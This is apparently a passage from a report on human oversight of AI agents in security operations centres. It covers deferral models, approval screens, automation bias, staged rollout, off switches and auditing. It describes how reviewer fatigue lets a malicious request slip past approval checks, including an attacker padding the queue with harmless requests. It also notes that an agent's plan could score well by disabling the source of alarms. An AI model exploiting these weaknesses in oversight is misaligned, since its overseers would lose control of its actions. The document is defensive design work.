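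In learning to defer, a second model learns which cases to pass to a person. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to prioritising alerts. One model proposed a priority, and another decided whether to accept it or ask an analyst, then learned from the analyst's answers. The team used two public collections of network traffic and simulated about 400 alerts an hour, with one analyst whose time was limited. The table shows how often critical alerts received the right priority, counting only alerts that the deferral step had time to process.

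| Method | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Deferral policy that does not adapt | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Deferral policy that learns from the analyst | 97.7% | 100% |

On UNSW-NB15, the learning policy also cut its requests from about 16 an hour at the start to 10 at the end. But on CICIDS2017, it processed only 348 of 553 critical alerts before the analyst's time ran out. The rest kept the first model's priority, so about 86% of all critical alerts, rather than 100%, had the right priority.

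The simulated analyst returned the correct answer from the dataset, so every deferred alert was classified correctly. This favours any method that picks the right alerts to defer. The system also stores the analyst's answers and reuses them for matching alerts. If a real analyst mistakenly labelled an attack "harmless", the system could dismiss the same attack repeatedly. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no way to revise a stored answer.

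*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) comes closer to the cost calculation for the laptop. Its method divides fraud alerts among several reviewers with limited capacity and gives missed fraud and false alarms different costs. A SOC could use the same approach to send domain-controller cases to the analysts who judge them best, but it would first need records of how often each analyst had been right.

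## Which actions should a person approve, and does approval catch mistakes?

Jalalvand and colleagues' experiments on deferral used a simulated analyst who was always right. A real analyst may approve a harmful action, reject a necessary one or answer too late. A SOC therefore has to decide which actions are worth an analyst's time and check whether the analyst's approval prevents mistakes.

### Advising or acting

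In *AI Should Guide, Not Decide*, Davis argues that AI should inform high-impact security decisions but people should make them. Davis, a researcher at Cisco, which owns Splunk, once locked every user out of a Windows system while trying to make it more secure, and the company lost a day's work. Davis considers how well defined a task is and how much harm an error would do. Well-defined tasks, such as blocking suspicious logins, can be automated even when errors would be harmful, if there are safeguards and a way to reverse the action. A person should usually decide how to respond to an incident, because mistakes are harmful and the right response depends on context. In Davis's example, an AI system mistakes urgent maintenance during an outage for an attack and disables critical accounts.

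Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that a company can automate a whole investigation and still have the response wait for one person's click. He would have people set limits beforehand and approve only the important decisions. Within those limits, he expects companies to accept that perhaps 1–2% of automatic actions will respond to false alarms and have to be reversed. His figure is for the errors companies would tolerate, not for errors measured in practice, and the models in Barnes's simulator acted wrongly far more often.

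Vendors of automatic response make the same argument about delay. SentinelOne told Help Net Security that people respond more slowly at night and on weekends, while attacks take no longer than usual. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) reports that Blackpoint Cyber's product contains attacks on user accounts in less than two minutes on average. Neither announcement gives the number of accounts or computers the product cut off by mistake.

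Both sides have a commercial interest, since Cisco develops AI models that assist security teams, and SentinelOne and Blackpoint sell automatic response. Their positions are closer than their slogans. Davis would let AI carry out actions with explicit approval and narrow permissions, and Slankamenac would put some actions off-limits to it. They disagree mainly about quick, limited containment during an incident. Slankamenac would let the software isolate a single laptop within seconds if the evidence is clear, whereas Davis would generally keep people in charge of incident response.

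Many teams are still closer to Davis's position. Tines, which sells automation software, surveyed 70 security practitioners and found that 64% used AI for detection but only 26% used it for containment, according to *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), a Cybersecurity Dive article that Tines sponsored.

### Sorting actions by consequence

Government agencies, which have no product to sell, recommend approval for only some actions. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on 1 May. TechInformed reports that the guidance requires a person's approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. According to CyberScoop, the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those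 are.

Four properties of an action matter most in deciding whether a person should approve it. The first is whether someone can undo its effects as well as the command itself. One click releases an isolated payroll server, but the payslips will still be late. The second is the blast radius, or how many systems and people a mistake would affect. The third is whether the action changes anyone's access rights, because a new administrator account permits many further actions, and disabling an account may lock out the person who would have fixed the mistake. The fourth is how much harm a delay would do, which is high while ransomware is spreading and low once an attack is over.

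The table applies these properties to six actions. "Notice after" means that the action runs immediately and an analyst can reverse it.

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Cost of delay | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an employee's laptop | One person stops working | Within minutes | High | Notice after |
| Disable an employee's account | One person can't log in | Within minutes | High | Notice after |
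| Disable the account that processes payments | Customers can't pay | Yes, but the lost sales remain | High | Approval before |
| Restore a server from a backup | Recent data and evidence disappear | Only if someone copied the disk first | Usually low | Approval before |
| Isolate the login server | Nobody can log in | Yes, if administrators can still get in | Very high | Two approvers |
| Delete security logs | Evidence disappears | No | Very low | Never automated |

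A company could reasonably sort some of these differently. Under the joint guidance, for example, an agent's request to delete logs would be held until a person had reviewed it, while under the table the agent can't delete them at all. The payments account is the hardest case. As Tines points out, an analyst can't tell from a risk score whether disabling such an account will pause a background task or stop customers from buying anything. The approver should therefore be someone who knows the service, and the SOC needs that person's phone number before the incident.

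Requiring two approvers protects the login server against a mistaken isolation but makes a necessary one less likely. If each approver independently rejects 10% of necessary isolations, requiring both to approve blocks 19% of them. A disagreement should lead to a milder action, such as Microsoft's narrower containment for domain controllers, instead of no action. The second approver shouldn't see the first one's answer, or their errors may not be independent.

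Making an action reversible can remove the need for approval. In an article for the training organisation SANS, security specialist Zeltser gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. If the agent deletes messages permanently, a person should approve each deletion. But if it moves them to a quarantine folder, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

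### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A company then has to record these decisions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table with one row for each security workflow in which a mistake by the AI would be damaging or hard to reverse. It cites a SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under strict policy and another 39% used it informally, with no policy.

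Each row gives a level of autonomy to each kind of action in the workflow. There are five levels:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

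Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because the AI can then act without anyone approving the individual action. A row for malware on company computers might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Containing malware on company computers |
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Isolate a laptop: Conditional, up to five an hour. Isolate a server: Supervised |
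| Accountable person | The head of the SOC, by name |
| Gate | The analyst on duty can reverse any laptop isolation and must approve any server isolation |
| Residual risk | An employee may lose an hour's work. The hourly limit caps the number affected |
| Reevaluation trigger | Three mistaken isolations in a month, or a new model version. The row expires on 31 March 2027 |

The expiry date means that the permission continues only if somebody renews it. Without one, an engineer's trial setting could remain in force for years. The matrix is only a policy document, so each row also needs a software setting or a manual check to enforce it. In this example, the policy gate could check the expiry date and, from 1 April, send every laptop isolation to an analyst.

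### How many approvals a person can check

If a SOC receives 400 approval requests a day and an analyst needs six minutes to check the evidence for each, the checks take 40 hours a day, which would occupy five analysts for full eight-hour shifts. If the requests arrive evenly, about 17 come in each hour, and one analyst can check 10. With only one analyst working, about 53 requests are waiting after eight hours, and the newest will wait more than five hours.

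At 30 seconds each, one analyst can get through all 400 in 3 hours and 20 minutes, but that leaves little time to check each one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that volunteers who spent about half a minute per request approved roughly a quarter of the harmful ones, even with the best of four approval screens.

AI agents that write software already generate this many approval requests, and some users have stopped reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with such agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent acted without a prompt, because some users switch prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed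 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines, and a SOC shouldn't take it as proof that the agent deserves more authority.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two safeguards for such agents. One sends a person five approval requests, and the other sends 300. A malicious action late in the series of 300 is more likely to get through, because by then the reviewer expects every request to be harmless. These results come from a model of fatigue, not from tests on people. An attacker could exploit this effect by triggering dozens of harmless requests before the malicious one.

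The most direct remedy is to ask for approval less often. If 340 of the 400 requests concern laptops and ordinary accounts, and those actions run without approval and are reported afterwards, reviewing the remaining 60 at the full six minutes each takes six hours. Some coding agents also let a person approve a whole plan instead of each step. Many tools offer an "always allow" button, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that using it silently expands what the agent may do.

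### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The best evidence from security work is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which Microsoft tested its own agent for judging emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Microsoft recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company, gave each of them 25 emails, and paid them partly for speed and accuracy. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

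The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create errors. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached a plausible reason. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 email the explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst received one phishing email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Planted error | Misjudged without the agent | Misjudged with the agent |
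|---|---|---|
| Phishing email labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |

Analysts who saw the false "harmless" verdict were almost three times as likely to miss the phishing email. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. It was partly reasonable for them to defer, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since analysts with the agent always saw this email after the ones marked malicious, while analysts without the agent saw the emails in random order.

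The trial was too small to rule out that analysts rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. Bono concludes that they do not, because the six-point difference in the second row was not statistically significant. But by a standard approximation, the true effect could be anything from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. These emails were also hard to judge, as analysts without the agent got nearly half of them wrong.

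The agent still made the analysts much more productive. If they read only the emails it marked malicious, they found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the group without it, or 3.1 times as many if the agent made errors and more of the emails were malicious. Bono therefore recommends closing the "harmless" emails without review, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But analysts with the agent caught 54% of the phishing emails it had wrongly labelled harmless, and without review they would catch none. If 119 of 1,000 reported emails were malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall would label 881 harmless, including 24 phishing emails. Analysts who read all 881 would find about 13 of those, or one for every 68 emails read. That may be too few for routine review, but it is a good reason to review a sample.

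Studies of daily work in SOCs offer less evidence about errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises one in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to LLMs over ten months, mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. In another, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, summaries written entirely by an LLM often left out critical details or got facts wrong. An analyst who approves an action after reading only such a summary can't notice what it omits. Thurner and colleagues call for experiments that compare senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without an LLM.

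*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects medical experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI support, their estimate moved across a clinically important threshold. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often experts switched from right to wrong, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

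Expertise may offer some protection against following wrong AI advice. In a study of military decisions, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, with much weaker effects where experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to care about the result. Low motivation and unfamiliar work don't explain the result of Bono's trial, in which professionals did familiar work and earned more for accuracy.

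### Explanations and the approval screen

An explanation from the model may make review worse. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) likewise found that over-reliance fell as the explanation made the AI's mistake easier to spot. The 286 participants did tasks unrelated to security.

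For the login server, "contacted 340 machines, a pattern typical of a spreading attack" is a poor explanation, because an inventory tool could produce the same pattern. A link to the change ticket for two o'clock would let the analyst see the likely mistake in seconds. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a small study with simulated tasks, suggests giving experienced analysts counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the verdict to change.

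Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested how screen layout affects approval. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each person approved or rejected 12 requests from an AI agent, six of which were harmful. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks permitted but contains the individual invoice rows.

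| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The fourth screen had a sentence above the buttons explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the log entries that showed this. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging that information is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens.

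A SOC's results would probably differ, since its analysts are trained but far fewer than half of the requests they see are harmful. The sentence about consequences would still suit the case of the two gateways. "Isolate SRV-0388" looks routine unless the analyst also reads "after this, the SOC will receive no logs from the branch office." Ordinary code can produce that sentence from the network map, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on the model's account of its own action. The code can also miss consequences. In a separate test, the software that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built to detect them found 89.2% of 120 violations.

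The approval must also apply only to the action on the screen. If the model changes the target afterwards, the gate should require a new approval. The screen should also show earlier refusals for the same machine, in case the model is proposing a different action that would have the same result as a refused one.

### Keeping reviewers alert

One way to reduce over-reliance is to show the evidence first. The analyst reads the EDR record, the machine's tier and any change tickets, chooses an answer, and only then sees the model's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who decided before seeing the AI's advice relied on it less. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct answers. Deciding first also takes longer, so a SOC might reserve it for actions that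 need approval from two people.

A review screen can also require a reason for each approval. People tend to take whichever option needs less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task and were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If analysts must write a reason only when they refuse, approving is easier than refusing. The screen should therefore require a reason for either decision, and the reason should name a fact, such as "no change ticket, and the owner confirms no scheduled work", because an analyst can write "looks fine" without checking anything.

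A SOC also needs to measure whether the checking works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often as they tire, and rotating people between tasks. But the approval rate alone is hard to interpret because, if one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a careful reviewer approves about 99% of them and a careless one approves all of them.

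Planting errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers receive proposals with important errors, and the system blocks these proposals before they can take effect. A SOC could plant a request to isolate a healthy payroll server and see whether the analyst approves it. If reviewers catch 24 of 30 such errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. At one planted error a day, the test takes a month. It should include attacks that the model recommends dismissing, because Bono's analysts missed these more often when they had the agent. The test also provides the reviewer's error rate for use in the threshold formulas.

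Finally, the system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Tines advises against letting silence count as permission by accident, which is right for the payments account. But refusing by default can be just as dangerous when ransomware is spreading. For the login server, the system could call a second analyst after five minutes and apply the narrower containment after ten. Managers would have authorised that step in advance, so the system wouldn't be treating silence as consent. If nobody answers a recommendation to close an alert, the alert stays open.

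## How is a tool given authority in stages, and what happens when a check fails?

People who approve actions make mistakes, and deterministic checks can fail too. In July 2024, with no attacker or language model involved, a faulty file passed an automated check at CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, and crashed Windows computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* puts the number at 8.5 million.

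### How the CrowdStrike file passed

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program on each protected computer, contains templates for recognising kinds of behaviour. Engineers send out small data files with rules that fill in these templates, so they can respond to a new attack without changing the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template introduced that February for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data.

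1. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nothing compared the two numbers when CrowdStrike built the sensor.
2. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The first rules sent to customers did the same.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st input. The validator compared it with the definition, found 21 inputs in both, and passed it.
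4. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It had no check for the end of the list, so it read an invalid memory address. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the rules because of a stress test in March, the success of four earlier rules, and "trust in the checks" that the validator performed. The earlier rules' success was poor evidence because none of those rules had used the 21st input.

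CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing it protected computers that connected afterwards, but 99% of the usual number of sensors were not online again until about 29 July. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It classed the data files as configuration, not code, and did not release them in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent this file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited for the results, only about 85,000 would have failed.

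CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. Engineers test each template with specific values in every field, and they test every new rule, not just the first one for a template. New rules go to a small group of computers and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive the files. The length check prevents this crash, and the staged release limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

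A policy gate could fail in the same way if its list of fields differed from the one used by the program that builds the commands. The gate and the program should therefore read the same definition, and a test should send a request through to a spare machine instead of stopping when the gate approves it.

### Failures across many companies

In April 2025, Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, locked people out of their accounts at many organisations after flagging their passwords as leaked. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, administrators suspected false alarms because the affected accounts had unique passwords. Microsoft acknowledged generating alerts by mistake, though customers received differing explanations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one lockout and notes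 that Microsoft's service health page showed no problem at the time.

One administrator reported about six blocked accounts. A limit of five actions an hour would barely have helped at that company, and six lockouts could easily look like a real attack. Only Microsoft could see that the same thing was happening at other companies, so a vendor also has to limit the total number of actions its automation takes across customers.

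An AI tool can also do damage when its input is faulty. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, uses a machine-learning model (not a language model) to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into the list of traits the model uses. The list grew from its usual 60 or so entries to more than the software's limit of 200, and Cloudflare's systems automatically sent it to the whole network (Cloudflare, 2025).

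The newer version of the software stopped and returned errors. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots also blocked many real people. The main disruption lasted about three hours. At first the engineers suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing as the system produced a new list every five minutes, only some of which were bad.

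Zero scores could also mislead a SOC. If software replaces a missing confidence value with zero, the gate may treat every alert as harmless. The software should leave the value missing and send the case to a person. Cloudflare has since changed its software to keep using the last good list when a new one is unreadable. If there is no old list, it lets traffic through without a score. In a security gate, running actions unchecked would be dangerous, so a broken gate should execute nothing and alert the analyst.

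### Six stages of authority

A tool can be given authority in stages, starting where its mistakes do no harm. The table gives one possible set of tests for isolating laptops. The numbers are illustrative, and isolating servers would need separate ones.

| Stage | Entry test | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Saved evidence stops at the time of the alert | Catches 60 of 60 separate known attacks |
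| Simulation | The test network copies the services that laptops depend on | In 20 varied attacks, containment works, services stay up and the undo works |
| Shadow mode | The SOC has fixed the model version and the pass mark | 150 separate isolation recommendations, all confirmed |
| Approval of every action | Reviewers catch at least 24 of 30 planted errors | 30 isolations take effect and release correctly |
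| Automatic action on 5% of laptops | Caps, rollback and the off switch work in a drill | One month and 20 drills without an unexplained failure |
| All laptops, in growing groups | The previous group has met its exit test | Permission expires after six months unless renewed |

Replaying recorded cases takes few resources, but the SOC has to remove everything added to the case file after the alert, or the model may just read the analyst's conclusion. A recording also can't show what an action would have done, because the recorded events stay the same whatever the model recommends.

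*Advancing LLM-Based Security Automation with Customized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses simulation to test each plan a language model proposes. For each plan, the system copies a pair of virtual machines, one for the attacker and one for the defender. It applies the plan, for example by closing a port, and then launches a multi-step attack. It records whether the defensive commands ran, which attack steps succeeded and whether the defender's services stayed available. The system also uses these results to train the model.

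For training, Cao and colleagues combine these measurements into one feedback score. A SOC deciding whether to grant authority should require a pass on each, because stopping an attack doesn't make up for stopping the payroll system. A plan gets full marks on another of their scores if no alarms follow the defence, which it could also achieve by disabling the source of the alarms. They use a second language model to penalise extreme plans, but it may not catch every such case. The defence also starts before the attack, so the test is weaker evidence that a plan can remove an intruder who is already inside. The test runs on two virtual machines, so it can't show that isolating a login server would stop work across a company.

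In shadow mode, the tool receives live data and records what it would have done, while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its answers. This exposes the tool to software and working habits that nobody thought to include in the simulation. The comparison between its answers and the analysts' actions is still imperfect, because an analyst who isolates a laptop changes the evidence the tool receives next.

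The tool's recommendations first change live systems in the approval stage, so this stage tests whether the commands work. It provides weaker evidence of accuracy because reviewers tend to defer to automated recommendations, a tendency called automation bias.

The small group adds few real cases. If a company has 4,000 laptops and the tool recommends isolating two a day, a group of 200 would have one isolation every ten days. The SOC should also isolate some healthy laptops, with their users' agreement, and check that they disconnect and reconnect properly. The group should include different kinds of laptop. If 1% of all laptops have software that prevents them from reconnecting, a random group of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

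Working in stages doesn't have to slow every change. Cloudflare releases changes to one of its services to free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical customers. It still started more than 50 releases of that service in one week.

### Counting clean cases for laptops

The number of clean cases required depends on how many mistakes the company will tolerate. By the earlier cost estimates, isolating laptops automatically is cheaper than reviewing each case as long as fewer than one isolation in four is wrong. Eleven correct recommendations in a row would be enough to support an error rate below that limit, because a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time would have less than a 5% chance (0.75¹¹) of getting all eleven right. But employees would be unlikely to accept having their laptops isolated by a tool with that error rate.

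Suppose the company instead allows at most 2% of isolations to be wrong, the upper end of what Slankamenac expects companies to tolerate. By the 3/n rule, the tool must make about 150 recommendations without a mistake. A longer test can allow a mistake or two.

| Mistakes allowed | Recommendations needed | Time at two a day | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 75 days | 22% |
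| 1 | 240 | 120 days | 31% |
| 2 | 315 | 158 days | 39% |

Even a tool with half the permitted error rate will usually fail the shortest test, which is one reason to choose a longer one. The company has to choose the length before testing starts. If it starts with 150 cases and extends the test after each mistake, up to the length in the table's last row, a tool with a 2% error rate passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

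A case counts only if it is a separate incident in which the tool recommended isolation and an investigation confirmed that the laptop needed it. Correctly dismissed alerts don't count, because they provide little evidence of how often an isolation would be wrong.

### After the command runs

A success message doesn't prove that a command worked. After isolating a laptop, the software should test that another machine can't connect to it and that the laptop still reports to the EDR service. It should then look for the same attacker elsewhere. In the Akira case described earlier, blocking two accounts was not enough because the attackers had a third.

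The software should also watch for side effects, such as a sudden rise in failed logins. If a configuration change breaks something, the software can restore the old settings automatically. Automatically releasing an isolated machine is riskier, because an attacker who knew about this feature could cause failures to get the machine back online. When an isolation causes problems, the software should therefore call an analyst.

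Some actions should expire automatically, such as a block on an internet address, which might end after 24 hours because the address may pass to someone innocent. But when the time limit on a laptop's isolation runs out, the laptop should stay isolated until an analyst decides whether to release it. By the earlier cost estimates, releasing a laptop with only a 5% chance of infection costs $1,000 on average, assuming an infection would spread, while keeping it isolated costs $190.

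A rollback plan names the command that reverses an action, the person who may run it and the systems that person needs. The SOC should test the plan and time it before the tool goes live. In November 2025, restoring the old list solved Cloudflare's main problem, but the backlog of login attempts then overloaded its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes. A SOC that releases many computers at once should expect something similar.

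Caps limit the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it. The policy gate described earlier sends isolations to an analyst after the first five in an hour, but that still allows 40 without an analyst in an eight-hour night. A second cap, on how many laptops can be isolated at once, could stop the tool at ten.

The off switch needs testing too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing protection against a newly disclosed flaw, and an internal testing tool did not support the change. As Cloudflare (2025) reported that day, engineers turned the tool off with a switch that reaches every server within seconds. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. For 25 minutes, the resulting error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's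 web traffic.

An off switch has to work everywhere at once, so a staged release can't protect against a fault in it. The SOC should rehearse using the switch with every kind of action the tool can take. The switch should block new actions and cancel waiting ones, but leave isolated machines isolated until an analyst reviews them, since some may be infected.

People also have to be able to reach the off switch. During the November outage, most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to its dashboard. Cloudflare has since built backup ways for its staff to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using such emergency procedures on 7 April 2026. In a SOC, the off switch must not depend on the login server, because the tool may have just isolated that server.

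### Actions that only look reversible

Restarting a computer interrupts its work for only a few minutes, but it also clears the memory, which holds the running programs, their open network connections and sometimes encryption keys. Some malware exists only in memory, so a restart can remove both the malware and the best evidence of how it arrived. Isolating the computer from the network leaves the memory intact. A gate can therefore require a saved copy of the memory before it allows a restart, with an exception if an analyst decides that waiting would let the attack do more harm.

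Undoing an action can also depend on an update that doesn't reach every machine. Computers use root certificates to determine which organisations they can trust to vouch for websites and software. After an update on 30 April 2026, Microsoft's Defender antivirus began flagging some of these certificates as malware (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Some administrators found that Defender had removed them. DigiCert, which issues the certificates, says that a corrected update should restore them automatically (Hanspal, 2026, *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*). But Notebookcheck reports that administrators who restricted updates had to check the restoration by hand, and some users still saw the false alert on a later version.

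Other effects are permanent. In April 2025, a machine-learning model at Microsoft wrongly marked emails with Adobe links as spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft corrected this by reprocessing the affected links. By then, links to people's personal and work documents had also reached ANY.RUN, an outside service that analyses suspicious files and links. Reprocessing could not make that information private again. A SOC should therefore treat sending evidence to an outside service as an action, even though it changes nothing on the company's computers.

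### When the tool loses authority

The 150 clean cases apply to one version of the model in one environment. If the version changes, the gate should return the tool to the approval stage until the new version has passed a replay and a short period in shadow mode. The replay must include alerts that the old version closed, because a new version is most likely to isolate healthy laptops in response to these. The SOC should also run its fixed test cases every day to catch unannounced changes.

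Another option is to return to the old version, if it is still available. In a separate error, from 25 April 2025, a Microsoft model moved legitimate messages from Gmail accounts to junk folders. Six days later, according to Digitpatrox, Microsoft announced that it had fixed this by returning to the previous model. Customers of a hosted language model may not have this option, because the provider can retire the old version.

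A rise in overturned decisions should also reduce the tool's authority. Suppose the SOC reviews isolations in batches of 50 and returns the tool to the approval stage if at least three in a batch were wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, about 1.4% of batches will trigger this rule by chance. If the rate has risen to 10%, 89% of batches will trigger it. But at two isolations a day, each batch takes 25 days. The rule also works only if somebody investigates isolations that nobody has complained about.

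A merger, a new version of the EDR software or a broken inventory feed should therefore restrict the tool before any mistakes appear. The restriction can be narrow, so that only laptops from a newly acquired company go back to shadow mode. Knowing which changes matter is harder. Cloudflare's outage in November, for example, began with a change to database permissions rather than to the bot model itself. A SOC can list every system that supplies the tool with data or carries out its commands, and have the gate require approval again whenever one of them changes. The gate can reduce the tool's authority automatically, but a named person should decide when to restore it.

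## What do auditors need, and can a tool with variable outputs provide it?

An auditor who visits the company a year later has to judge hundreds of isolations from the few she has time to examine. How many she must examine depends on the kind of control. If a control always handles the same kind of case in the same way, she may be able to judge all such cases from one example, which is why auditors value determinism. A policy gate works this way but a language model doesn't, so she has to test them differently.

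### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 2201* (2007) sets out how auditors test the controls behind a company's financial statements. An auditor tests a control's design by determining whether it would achieve its purpose if people operated it as prescribed, and tests its operation by determining whether it actually worked that way. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026) from GAO, the US government's audit office, makes a similar distinction for federal computer systems.

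The policy gate could fail either test. If its rules treat the payroll server as an ordinary Tier-2 machine even on the last day of the month, the design is faulty, however well the code runs. If somebody switched off the Tier-0 rule in March, the design was sound but the control stopped operating.

The PCAOB's standard ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. Auditors also can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a year without an outage doesn't show that the gate protects the login server, since the model may never have recommended isolating it.

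### One item or a sample

Suppose analysts approved 300 server isolations last year. The auditor can't assume that they took the same care each time. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* (the board's older numbering) therefore calls for auditors who rely on a manual control to test how consistently people apply it. The auditor would sample approvals from different months and compare each with the evidence the analyst had.

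The gate needs far fewer test cases. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB, 2021) lists the consistent application of predefined business rules among the benefits of information technology. The PCAOB generally considers an automated control lower risk, which reduces the evidence an auditor needs. The lower risk depends on the company's general IT controls, which govern who can change programs, who has access to them and how the computers run. In practice, an auditor may test a single request for each of the gate's rules.

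The inference from that request to all the others has three steps:

1. The gate applies the same code and rules to every request of this kind.
2. It handled the test request correctly.
3. Nobody changed the code, the rules or the data behind them during the year.

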